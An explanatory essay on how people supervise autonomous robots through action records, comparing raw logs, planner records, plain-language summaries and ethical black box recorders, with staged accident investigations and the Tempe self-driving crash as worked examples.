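# Supervising robots through understandable records of what they did

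## What robots record about their own actions

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and carries out physical tasks without a person steering each movement. It is valuable largely because nobody has to stand beside it. *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language* (DeChant and Bauer, 2022) gives the example of a robot that moves many loads of construction material from place to place, a job that no one could practically watch from start to finish. The supervisor, who is responsible for checking the robot's work and stepping in, often has to find out afterwards what happened, which requires the robot to have stored some information.

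An action record is any stored information about what a robot did, from gigabytes of sensor readings to a single English sentence. These records differ in what a reader can learn from them and how much the reader should trust them, and people who study robot supervision disagree about which ones matter most.

### From sensor readings to motor commands

A mobile robot with an arm typically carries cameras, a distance sensor, and encoders, which measure how far each wheel has turned and each joint has bent. Software combines these readings into an estimate of where the robot is and what is around it, selects a movement, and sends commands to the motors, such as a speed for the left wheel or an angle for the elbow. It then reads the sensors again and corrects the movement, repeating this loop many times a second. The raw log is the unedited, time-stamped stream of sensor readings, internal states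 and motor commands from this loop.

Raw logs grow fast. HERB, a research robot for household tasks, typically generated 0.1 gigabytes a minute and 0.5 at peak times, according to a 2012 figure cited in *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han, Allspaw and colleagues, 2019). At the typical rate, an eight-hour working day produces 48 gigabytes of logs.

Some robots get from the estimate to the movement through explicit steps. Planning software divides the task into smaller and smaller tasks until it reaches primitives, the simplest actions that the system can describe. In Han and colleagues' example of picking up an object, the robot locates the object, drives to it and grasps it, and grasping divides further into reaching, grabbing and drawing the arm back. Because every action in this tree has a name, the software can store the names as it goes and trace a failure upwards. For example,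 if the software finds no set of joint angles that would bring the hand to the object (a calculation called inverse kinematics), the reach fails, which makes the grab and then the whole grasp fail. Han and colleagues would have the robot report this to an expert as "No valid inverse kinematics solution was found" and to a bystander as "I could not reach the object."

Other robots run on a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical settings come from training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the network improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The network takes in camera images and other readings, and DeChant and Bauer point out that its output may simply be rotations and joint movements for the wheels and arms. No part of that computation has to correspond to a named step such as "reach", so a robot may reach for a cup and still leave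 a log that contains only images and joint angles. People who want a list of steps have to infer it, usually from egocentric video, which is video from the robot's own camera.

Some systems record both a plan before the action and a report after it, and the two can disagree. In one set-up from *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), which uses a text-only household simulation, a language model writes a plan of two to five short subtasks, such as "take the mug". A separate executor then works through the subtasks one at a time and ends each with a one-sentence account of what it did.

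### ALFRED and its planning language

DeChant and Bauer's experiments use ALFRED (Action Learning From Realistic Environments and Directives), a 2019 dataset that pairs about 25,000 English instructions with demonstrations by a virtual robot in simulated homes. Each demonstration is an episode, one bounded stretch of robot activity such as a single household task. ALFRED's makers wanted to train robots to follow instructions, but the instructions also describe what the robot did at several levels of detail, so they suit research on action records. Researchers still use the dataset for its original purpose. *AgentSpec* (2026), for example, tests robot software on seven ALFRED tasks, one of each type, including putting a heated apple in the fridge and placing a clean mug on the coffee machine.

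A planning program worked out the demonstrations using PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a notation from 1998 for describing a problem to planning software. A PDDL description of a household lists the kinds of thing in it, the statements that can be true or false of those things, and the available actions, with the conditions each action needs and the changes it makes. *SCOPE* (2026) reprints ALFRED's vocabulary, in which "holds" is true when the robot has a given object in its hand and "isCool" becomes true once the robot has cooled the object.

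The programmer states the goal as a set of conditions that should be true at the end. On ALFRED's *Data Generation* page on GitHub, the goal of putting an apple in the microwave consists of two conditions: every door and cabinet is shut, and some object of type "apple" is inside some receptacle of type "microwave". The planner searches for a sequence of actions that would make the conditions true. The sequence it selects is the planner record, a list of steps such as "go to the fridge".

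### One apple at four levels

*Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions* (DeChant, Akinola and Bauer, 2023) includes a figure showing an ALFRED episode in which the virtual robot slices an apple, chills it and throws it away. The figure gives the steps in English and a one-sentence summary, but not the small movements that make up each step. The movements in the table come from another ALFRED episode, in which the robot carries a pan from the stove to the counter, puts an apple in it and slices the apple. The data-sharing site Hugging Face hosts a copy of that episode's complete file.

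| Level | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Primitive moves (pan episode, the walk to the stove) | Look down 15°; move ahead 25 cm; turn left 90°; move ahead 25 cm, eleven times; look down 15° |
| Planner record (chilled apple) | GotoLocation countertop; PickupObject knife; GotoLocation apple; SliceObject apple; GotoLocation fridge; PutObject knife fridge; GotoLocation sinkbasin; PickupObject apple; GotoLocation fridge; CoolObject apple; GotoLocation garbagecan; PutObject apple garbagecan |
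| Narrative log (chilled apple) | The robot went to the countertop and picked up the knife. It went to the apple, sliced it, and put the knife in the fridge. It went to the sink, picked up the apple, took it to the fridge and cooled it. Then it went to the garbage can and threw the apple in. |
| Summary (chilled apple) | "throw out a chilled piece of apple" |

The primitive moves show the robot's route but not its purpose. The pan episode has 38 of them, and 15 make up the single planner step of walking to the stove. A supervisor who read only those 15 lines would see that the robot moved forward and turned left, but not that it was heading for the stove. Even these moves are coarser than what a physical robot would log. ALFRED's robot has no motors, so when it picks up the pan, the file records the whole grasp as one entry, with the pan's outline in the camera image. A real arm would have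 produced joint angles and motor commands throughout the grasp.

A planner record gives the purpose of an action but omits the route and anything that happened by accident. If a robot knocked over a glass on its way to the stove, the record would still read "GotoLocation stoveburner". A more serious weakness is that a planner record shows what the software intended. DeChant and Bauer observe that such records would be completely reliable if every action went as planned, but that nobody can assume this in the real world. ALFRED comes close to this condition by design. According to its GitHub page, the program that generates episodes discards failed executions, and a second program replays the saved episodes to check that they run again. Plans therefore match events far more often in ALFRED than they would in a kitchen with a wet floor.

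One remedy is to record each step's outcome beside the step. In the ALFRED-based test that *MemCompiler* (2026) uses, the simulator returns a message after every action stating that the action succeeded, or that it was invalid and why. A log that included those messages would show what happened more accurately than the plan alone. A physical robot doesn't get such messages, though, and must use its own sensors to determine whether the cup is in its hand.

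The narrative log is a chronological account in ordinary language, made from other action records. DeChant and colleagues made theirs by rewording the planner record, so that "GotoLocation" became "go to". The log is easier to read than its source, but less precise and no more trustworthy. The full planner record for the pan episode gives the coordinates of the apple the robot picked up. The same file lists apples at three positions in that kitchen, and "pick up the apple" could mean any of them. People who describe the steps in their own words sometimes put detail back. One description of the chilled-apple episode places the knife in the refrigerator "on the left of the mug", which the planner's wording leaves out.

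A summary is a short narrative log that leaves out most steps, and whoever writes it decides which ones. The seven-word summary about the chilled apple describes the job fairly but omits the knife, which is still in the fridge. The omission is understandable because ALFRED's one-sentence summaries were originally written as descriptions of the goal, and the knife was only a means to it. But a supervisor in a house with small children may need to know about the knife more than anything else in the episode.

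Three people independently described the pan episode, and their summaries have the same gap. One wrote that the robot sliced the apple in the pan, another added that the pan was on a shelf, and the third said it was at the back of the counter and counted three slices. None of them mentioned that the pan came from the stove, or that the file ends with the slicing, without a step in which the robot puts the knife down.

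### What happened, why, and who answers for it

A supervisor who finds a knife in the fridge may have several questions that require different evidence. The most basic is what happened, including whether the robot put the knife there, when, and what it did next. The supervisor can learn this from an action record if it is accurate and detailed enough.

Han and colleagues also distinguish summarization, which shortens the description of a robot's activities, from explanation, which gives insight into the reasons for them. Asking why the robot put the knife in the fridge is asking for an explanation, and the planner record for the chilled apple does not contain one. A likely guess is that the virtual robot, which can hold only one thing at a time, had to empty its hand before it could pick up the apple, and that the goal did not rule out the fridge as a place for knives. But this guess is based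 only on the list of steps, and to confirm it, someone would have to examine how the planner arrived at that list. A neural network that puts out only joint movements would not produce even a list of steps.

Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to answer for their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. If someone reaches into the fridge and cuts their hand, that duty might fall on the householder who gave the order, the company that sold the robot or the programmers who wrote the goal. A record of the robot's steps would help establish the facts, but neither the record nor a perfect explanation of the planner's choice would settle which of these people should have foreseen the problem.

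### When the supervisor looks

The record's importance depends on when a person pays attention. In live supervision, someone watches the robot as it works and can stop it. That person would see the knife go into the fridge and could take it out. The record then matters little, except as a check on the watcher's memory, but live supervision takes an hour of human attention for every hour of robot work, or somewhat less if one person watches several robots.

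Intermittent supervision takes less of a person's time. The robot works alone and calls someone if it needs help, for example because it cannot open a door. That person has not seen what led up to the problem, so they need a quick account of the last few minutes. This works only for problems that the robot's software can detect. The knife would never have prompted a call, because no step had failed and the apple was sliced, cold and in the bin, as the goal required.

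A supervisor who reviews an episode that nobody watched can learn only what a record preserves or what she can infer from the state of the kitchen. If she read only the summary, she would learn about the apple but not the knife. She would learn about both from the narrative log, but only if she read as far as the sixth of its twelve steps, which she might not do if she had four hundred episodes to review from that day.

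There are three views on what a robot's supervisor needs most. DeChant and Bauer argue for short accounts in plain language, and say that understanding why a robot did something in some ways requires knowing what it did. Advocates of the ethical black box, a protected recorder for robots modelled on the aircraft flight data recorder, put complete recordings first. Others put the robot's reasons first, because a person who understands why a robot acted can better predict what it will do next.

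## The case for a readable account of what the robot did

DeChant and Bauer want robots to give short accounts of their work in plain language and to answer questions about it. In its strongest form, their argument rests on five claims:

1. Robots will do much of their work where nobody can watch it live.
2. Somebody should nevertheless know what they did.
3. A robot with a learned controller may leave no log that a person can read.
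4. A log that a person could read would take too long to get through.
5. People understand a short account in plain language quickly and accurately.

The claim that somebody should know what the robot did is a value judgement. DeChant and Bauer hold that people must at least "understand and reliably track" what robots do for robots to operate safely and lawfully, and few would disagree. The other four claims are empirical, and each could be true of some robots but not others.

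### Whether anyone can watch

DeChant and Bauer call live oversight impractical for software as well as for robots. A program that holds hundreds of text conversations with customers in a day would overwhelm anyone who tried to follow them all. But the obstacle is the staff time required, and one person can watch several machines. *HELP* (2026) describes a method for improving robots after their basic training, in which two people supervise twelve robots at once. One watches the camera feeds from a virtual-reality station. The other works on site, resets the robots, and carries a wireless keyboard that can instantly trigger a human takeover of any of them.

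Over an eight-hour shift, that comes to 16 hours of human work for 96 hours of robot work. That much supervision makes sense in training, where the robots share a site and every takeover produces useful data. At the same ratio, 10,000 household robots would need nearly 1,700 people on duty at any moment, all of them looking into strangers' homes.

Some people don't watch a system work even when they could. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied developers who use software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as adding a feature to existing code. The developers rarely monitored the agents in real time and instead checked the results afterwards, for example by comparing versions of the code or running tests.

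However, many systems don't run unwatched for long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed software systems in 26 fields, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Someone who checks in that often has little need for a summary. For these systems, the claim that nobody can watch is a prediction about future, longer runs.

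### Why a complete log is not enough

DeChant and Bauer's first argument against simply logging a robot's every turn, movement and decision is that a learned controller may leave no named steps to report. Such a controller is a neural network, and it may output only joint and wheel movements.

Some newer designs do produce words as the robot works. In *MEM* (2026), the upper level of a learned controller chooses the robot's next subtask and keeps a running summary, in words, of what has happened. To create training examples, the researchers gave an ordinary language model the subtasks from a recorded episode, marked as successes or failures, and asked it to summarise what mattered for the rest of the task. A robot cleaning a kitchen might keep a note that it has put a plate in the cabinet and picked up a bowl.

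Notes of this kind are meant to help the robot choose its next action, not to help a supervisor review earlier ones. The researchers told the language model to remove or compress information where appropriate, so it might delete the knife in the fridge from the notes once no remaining step involved it. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) comes closer to what a supervisor needs. It includes a prompt for a language model to write an "operational log" of the robot's work, with actions, outcomes, errors and open questions in chronological order. A learned controller may still leave no readable record, depending now on what its designers build around it.

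Length is a more stubborn problem, because it grows with the amount of work. Suppose that ten robots each work for eight hours and record video throughout:

- 10 robots × 8 hours = 80 hours of video
- 80 hours ÷ 8 (playback at eight times normal speed) = 10 hours of watching

One supervisor could not finish watching a day's video in a working day. At eight times normal speed, she would have half a second to notice a robot that took four seconds to knock over a glass and drive on. Faster playback would save time but make such moments even harder to see.

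This arithmetic assumes that a person has to watch everything, but a computer might search the recordings for her. In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) considers giving a language model an agent's entire history in nearly raw form, and doubts that it would work. Reprocessing the whole history at every step would be very inefficient, agents may eventually run for decades, and current models perform worse when their input is very long. The inefficiency is mainly a problem for an agent that consults its own past before each move, since a supervisor who asks a few questions each evening needs far less computation.

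*Learning to Live* (2026) shows how such a system can avoid reprocessing the raw video for each question. A robot in an office building recorded 24 hours of video with its front camera. Software picked out 256 stretches that seemed eventful, wrote descriptions of them, and kept 1,296 still images, an average of one every 67 seconds. Each description has a time and a reference to the supporting images, so a person who doubts an answer can look at the original scene. The software did this work once, and every later question used the same store. Much of what the camera captured was other people's activity, such as arrivals, meetings and meals, so the demonstration is better evidence about recalling what a robot saw than about checking what it did.

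A log's length is a reason to give people a shorter account to read, but not to delete the log. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) compared memories by how often they led a robot to the right room first. With the full history of sightings, the robot chose correctly 85.2% of the time, against 77.0% and 76.0% for two memories that held only written summaries. A simple rule that used the most recent sightings and no language model reached 82.1%, partly because it updated after every room while the summaries updated nightly. The test concerned the robot's own searches, but a summary that omits details the robot needs could also omit details its supervisor needs.

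### Summaries, questions and replies

DeChant and Bauer proposed a group of research tasks as a remedy at a robotics conference in 2021. In the published version, *Toward robots that learn to summarize their actions in natural language* (2022), they propose that robots should give concise summaries of their actions, answer questions about those summaries, and learn from people's responses. They meant the tasks to serve as research goals and as a way to measure progress.

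Their own experiments covered summaries in 2022 and, with Akinola, questions in 2023. DeChant's dissertation, *Learning to Remember, Summarize, and Answer Questions about Robot Actions* (2025), calls knowing what robots are doing the first step in understanding and controlling them, and adds a compact way to store episodes. Its abstract mentions no experiment in which a robot learned from a person's reply to a summary. This matters because a report would change the robot's behaviour through that reply. A supervisor who read about the knife in the fridge would want to reply that knives belong in the drawer, and to see the robot put them there next time.

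Questions are part of the proposal because every summary leaves something out. DeChant and colleagues trained a single model to write summaries and answer questions. For the chilled-apple episode, the prompt "summarize what you did" calls for the seven-word summary, and "narrate what you did" calls for all twelve steps. Other questions are about which objects were present ("Was there a fork?"), which actions the robot performed, and in what order. If a supervisor asks what the robot did just after it put the knife in the fridge, the right answer is "go to the sink basin".

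But she can ask that only if she already knows about the knife, and the seven-word summary gives her no reason to suspect it. She could ask a fixed list of questions about every episode, such as whether the robot left anything sharp or hot out of place, but these would catch only the hazards someone had thought to list.

People also want to ask about more than a robot's past actions. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a dataset of users' questions for robots, includes questions about how the robot knows when food is ready to serve, whether it will dry the dishes after washing them, and whether it enjoyed the task. An action record alone could not answer any of these.

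DeChant and Bauer describe reporting as the complement of following instructions, because it turns action into language rather than language into action. They reason that someone who gives a robot an order will naturally want a short account of what it did in response. A robot can learn either skill from the same pairs of words and actions, such as those in the ALFRED dataset, where people wrote the English descriptions after watching videos of the robot.

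A useful report has to cover more than the order did, though, because the robot may have done things that the person never asked for and might have forbidden. If the report just repeated the order in the past tense, she would learn only that the robot had finished.

Writing the account is also only the last of four stages in DeChant and Bauer's scheme. The robot must first choose what to remember, store it, and find the relevant parts. If it never stored an image of the knife, better summarising cannot recover it. Their 2022 experiments tested the final stage on episodes short enough to keep one image for every small movement, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic for a robot that works much longer.

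The preference for plain language depends on people understanding such an account quickly and accurately. DeChant and Bauer assert that they will, but don't test this on supervisors. A false summary can be as easy to read as a true one, and they also warn that people who come to expect accurate summaries may be unprepared for errors, or for deceit by someone who has hacked the robot.

### Earlier robots that described their work

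Robots were producing accounts in English several years before DeChant and Bauer's proposal. Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso, in *Verbalization* (2016), gave that name to the conversion of a robot's experience into language, as a parallel to visualization. They worked with a mobile robot at Carnegie Mellon University that accompanied visitors to meetings and carried objects to offices. Its developers wanted precise detail about its routes, while an office worker might only want to know why it was late. Rosenthal and colleagues therefore let a narration vary along three dimensions:

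| Dimension | What changes | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The vocabulary | Map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns and straight stretches; named places such as kitchens and corridors |
| Locality | The part of the route | The whole route; one building or floor; the area around one landmark |
| Specificity | The amount of detail | One overview; a summary for each floor; every stretch of the route |

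The settings combine in 36 ways. In one example, the robot travels from an office on the third floor to an office on the seventh. When the software is set to name places and describe the whole route in full detail, it lists seven stages: the first office, a corridor, the elevator, a bridge between buildings, a kitchen, another corridor and the second office. When it is set to give distances and times for the seventh floor only, in the least detail, it produces "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

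To produce these sentences, the software uses a map to label the points along the route, selects the part the reader wants and divides it into segments. It then fills in a sentence template for each segment and joins the sentences with "then". Rosenthal and colleagues generated narrations for 24 routes at all 36 settings and counted the words. Detailed narrations averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the settings, and overviews averaged 10 to 18. The counts show that the software can vary the length of its narrations, but the researchers did not measure whether this helped anybody understand the robot better.

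The software also worked from the route plan, and Rosenthal and colleagues did not yet distinguish a planned route from a completed one. Like a planner record, a narration made from the plan alone would leave out a detour around a blocked corridor.

*Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience* (Zhu, Perera and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea from routes to handling objects. The system ran on ARMAR-III, a two-armed kitchen robot at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and used sensor readings as well as the robot's plan. It added a line to a log whenever the robot began a new step of its plan, drove towards a new target, moved a hand a little further, or grasped or released something. One line records that the robot grasped a box of cereal on 28 March 2017 at 23:24:48. These lines formed the robot's episodic memory, a store of past events that a user could search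 by time and object. To make the results readable, the software used maps of the kitchen to replace the logged coordinates with phrases such as "near sideboard".

Sensor readings bring the account closer to what happened. The program inferred a grasp when the finger joints bent far enough in the closing direction, regardless of what the plan required at that moment, but fingers that closed on empty air might pass the same test. Zhu and colleagues evaluated the system in a simulation where the robot's movements did not fail, so the evaluation did not show what the system would write when a box slipped out of the robot's hand.

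Their detailed setting also shows how quickly a readable log becomes too long. One 21-word sentence records that the right hand moved 44.345375 mm from the centre of the table to a corner, at 8.869075 mm per second, which works out to five seconds of movement. A hand that kept moving for eight hours would generate 5,760 such sentences, or about 121,000 words, which would take more than eight hours to read at 240 words a minute. The concise setting describes another job in four steps: the robot moved to the sink, picked up a green cup, moved to a place setting and put the cup down.

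Adjustable detail has remained part of this research. Veloso told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, that such explanations should "attend to what the humans want to know". *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes an alert mode for matters that need the user's attention, an info mode that omits numerical values, and a debug mode that includes every detail.

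The systems of 2016 and 2017 relied on named actions, handwritten templates and maps with labelled places. A learned controller may not supply named actions for the templates, so DeChant and Bauer also trained models to write summaries directly from the robot's video. *Learning to Forget* (2026), which proposes a long-term memory for robots, cites the 2016 and 2017 systems alongside the 2021 task set.

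### Whether a report comes too late

A supervisor who reads a report after the work is over cannot use it to stop the robot. If a child reaches into the fridge at four o'clock and cuts her hand, an accurate report at six does not help her. A critic could therefore argue for putting the effort into live monitoring and stop controls instead.

Live monitoring has advantages. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes operators who guide a robot or take over its controls before it gets stuck. According to *HELP*, the person on site also comes to understand the robots' behaviour deeply by observing them over long periods, and might not learn as much from a page of summaries.

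People who step in can also make things worse. *Influence of Operator Expertise* cites search-and-rescue research by Robinson and colleagues in which some interventions helped, for instance by redirecting robots to cover the ground better or cope with difficult terrain, while others were unnecessary or a disadvantage. Requiring a person to approve every action beforehand can fail too, because, as *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) points out, someone who routinely approves everything provides no oversight.

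A robot can also give a readable account while it is still working. In *Explainability and Knowledge Representation in Robotics* (2020), Stulp, Bauer and colleagues propose adding a green button alongside the red emergency-stop button that robots carry. (This is Adrian Bauer of the German Aerospace Center, not DeChant's co-author.) The first press makes the robot say what it is doing, and the second makes it say why. They built a version for Rollin' Justin, a humanoid robot that cleans solar panels in a mock-up of a solar farm on Mars. If someone presses the green button while the robot is turning a panel, it names the action, the panel and the arm it is using. That could help a person decide whether to stop the robot, but someone still has to be there to press either button.

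DeChant and Bauer's proposal is mainly for the hours when nobody is watching the robot. Although an account of an episode comes after the fact, it can guide what people allow, correct or repair before the next one. A supervisor who learns that the robot left a knife in the fridge can take it out before anyone else opens the door. She can also bar the robot from handling knives until someone has changed its instructions. If the accounts show that it dropped three cups in a week, she can have its gripper checked.

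Software developers already review AI agents' work afterwards. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, this review includes correcting the output and giving the agent new instructions, and one participant described checking the agent's code "more stringently than if it was a person". But a developer can often fix faulty code before anyone uses it, while reviewing a robot's work afterwards can't undo physical damage, such as a broken vase.

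The strength of the reply therefore depends on how much time passes between an action and the harm it causes, and on whether the robot is likely to repeat the action. The knife could lie in the fridge for hours before anyone touched it, which leaves time for a report to help. A heavy arm that swings into a bystander injures them within a second, and only limits on its speed and force, sensors that detect people, or a stop control could prevent the injury. An account could still keep the arm from hitting someone else the next day if a person reads it before switching the robot back on.

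## The case for complete, protected recordings

After a robot injures someone, a short account of its day is unlikely to be enough. People will want to know what its sensors picked up and what its motors did in the seconds before the injury. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka, of the University of Oxford, propose that robots carry an ethical black box. Like an aircraft's recorder, it would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data about the robot's internal state. The word "ethical" refers to the people who deploy the robot, because Winfield considers it irresponsible to deploy one without a recorder.

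Winfield and Jirotka argue that investigators need the recorder to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that robots are unlikely to win public trust without one. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* argues that the law should require the recorder because it is otherwise "more or less impossible" to find out what a robot was doing just before an accident, and why.

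The claim about trust has less support. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* cites a poll in which 59% of people said that autonomous vehicles would be no safer than cars with human drivers. The poll shows that people have doubts, but not that a recorder would reduce them. A detailed record of a robot's mistakes could also make people trust it less, perhaps rightly.

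### Three questions for investigators

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, take their method from aviation and other industries where a failure can kill. Investigators there ask three questions, in this order:

1. What happened?
2. Why did it happen, and what weaknesses in the system does that reveal?
3. What changes would prevent a repeat?

The purpose is to learn rather than to blame. Airlines and hospitals usually separate safety investigations from disciplinary ones so that staff feel able to speak openly. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a successor to the ethical black box for systems of many interacting agents, would use the same record for blame-free learning and as evidence of who contributed to the harm.

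Winfield and colleagues work through the questions using an invented accident. Rose, an elderly woman with a care robot, falls while reaching for a high cupboard, and the robot fails to call for help. The recorder has no entry for the fall, but its data show that the robot had been losing its connection to the home's central hub on and off for a day and that its navigation sensors were producing errors. The robot had asked aloud several times for help with the connection.

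The investigators use why-because analysis to work out causes from these facts. They count an earlier event as a cause if the later event would not have happened without it. They also include things that should have happened but did not, such as the call for help. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall and that its silence resulted from several failures. Even if the robot had heard Rose, the lost connection would have stopped it from raising the alarm. Repeated wiping with disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the sensors, and the investigators learn about the wiping from the cleaner, not the recorder. They recommend adding a backup link over the mobile phone network and having the robot report connection faults to an engineer instead of to Rose.

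Winfield and colleagues invented both the accident and the data, so their example illustrates their method but isn't evidence that a real recorder would hold what investigators need.

### What the draft standard records

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard, free for anyone to read and use, for social robots, meaning robots that interact with people. The standard describes a software recorder that receives data from the robot's sensors, its actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement) and its decision-making software. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

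The module keeps three types of record. One identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. Another works as an index, giving the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. All the others are robot data records, which describe the robot's operation at a particular moment. The draft includes this example from a simple wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors (the table groups the sensor readings and leaves out a field for the record's length):

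| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | Date |
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | Time, to the millisecond |
| batL | 255 | Battery level |
| actV | 001: -175.54; 002: 102.09 | Angles of the left and right wheels |
| irSe | 0.23 on sensor 6; 0.15 on sensor 7; 0.05 on the other six | Infrared readings |
| decC | 0020: obstacle detected | Decision code and reason: turning left to avoid an obstacle on the right |
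| wifi | 1:255 | Connected, good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum |

An investigator could check the decision against the readings and confirm that two sensors differed from the rest when the robot decided to turn. The example gives the wheels' actual angles but not the angles the software commanded, although the format has a field for them. With both, the investigator could tell whether the software gave a bad command or a motor failed to carry out a good one.

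The recorder generally writes motor positions and short-range sensor readings most often. The draft suggests recording these every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds or less often. The recorder stores other events, such as a user's order to halt, when they occur. Each record includes the recorder's date and time, and a separate field holds the robot's time in case the two clocks differ.

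Storage is limited, so once the recorder is full, it overwrites its oldest records first. It therefore always holds the most recent stretch of activity. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours, and those in cars keep as little as 30 seconds.

These recordings are complete in that they can cover every part of the robot, but they don't contain every reading. A camera image in one of the draft's examples takes up 307,200 bytes, so recording one every ten seconds would produce 2,880 images, or about 0.9 gigabytes, in an eight-hour day. At its typical rate, the household robot HERB would produce 48 gigabytes of raw logs in the same time. The draft also makes nearly all the content optional, including sensor readings, movements and decisions, so a manufacturer could follow it without recording any decisions.

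The draft standard includes even less about protecting records. Its checksum is a short code calculated from a record's contents. A reader can recalculate it to detect accidental damage, but someone who deliberately altered the record could calculate a new one. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield calls the draft incomplete because it specifies only the data and their format.

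### Mock accidents

RoboTIPS, the research project behind the draft, also staged accidents to find out how people would use a recorder. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan for one of these, with an actor playing an 85-year-old woman who has a care robot. A neighbour and a paramedic who did not know about the accident beforehand would find her and serve as witnesses. A 2023 exercise concerned a girl who became too attached to a robot dog. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation, not the harm to the girl.

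*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise held in February 2024 at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, in a room the team had fitted out with shelves and boxes. The robot was an exoskeleton, a motorised frame worn on the arms. Its sensors detect electrical activity in the wearer's muscles, and its motors then help bend and straighten the elbows. A recorder stored twelve values every second. Six were the muscle readings and the resulting decisions to move, and six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

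In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift containers onto high shelves while Mike supervises him. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike accuses Paul of pushing him with the exoskeleton's added strength, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice. A box falls on his face, and another supervisor finds him unconscious on the floor.

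Volunteers played all the parts and made up their own lines. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole story beforehand, so that the others would experience the events as real witnesses would. Two more volunteers then arrived as investigators, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed the participants and a representative of the manufacturer, and then examined the recorder's data. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, did not know the story, but he had co-authored the 2020 framework that these exercises were meant to test.

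The recorder was most useful for explaining Paul's accident. Paul said that the exoskeleton had stopped responding and kept him from shielding his face. His manager thought that Paul was upset after the argument and had made a wrong movement. The data supported Paul, because all the values dropped to zero at the time of the accident, which indicated a complete loss of power. The team had deliberately disconnected the power while Paul was not moving a box. The investigators learned from the interviews that Paul had ignored advice to take a break and had not waited for a replacement supervisor, which the recorder could not show. With both kinds of evidence, they were highly confident about what had happened and why.

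The investigators could not settle whether Paul had pushed Mike. The recorder showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time of the scuffle, which suggested that he might not have. But an unplanned fault had kept the recorder from storing the muscle readings, so they had little confidence in that conclusion. The elbow data also could not rule out a push, since a person can shove someone with a shoulder without bending either elbow.

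For the third question, the investigators recommended a minimum distance between the wearer and co-workers, and a rule that a manager's instruction to stop work is binding. They also wanted an alarm for failed muscle sensors and a fail-safe to prevent a power cut from freezing the exoskeleton under load.

Neither investigator was an expert on exoskeletons, and they found the data hard to interpret, even with only twelve values to follow. They thought afterwards that they should have looked at the data before the interviews so they could ask better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. A row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed, so Winfield and colleagues propose a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is switched on and working. Without this entry, the zeros are weaker evidence of a power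 cut than they looked, but Paul's testimony and the stiff arm that the paramedic found supported the same explanation.

### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what detailed internal data can add when the accident is real. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator was sitting in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had recorded how its software classified the woman and where the software expected her to go:

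| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
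| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | None recorded | Operator takes the steering wheel |

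The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when it first detected the woman and at 39 when it hit her. An ordinary video would have shown that it failed to brake in time. The car's internal data also show that its sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the car missed her in the dark.

To explain the failure, the investigators combined these data with the rules Uber's engineers had written. The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. Each new label therefore erased the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. The engineers had also not accounted for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

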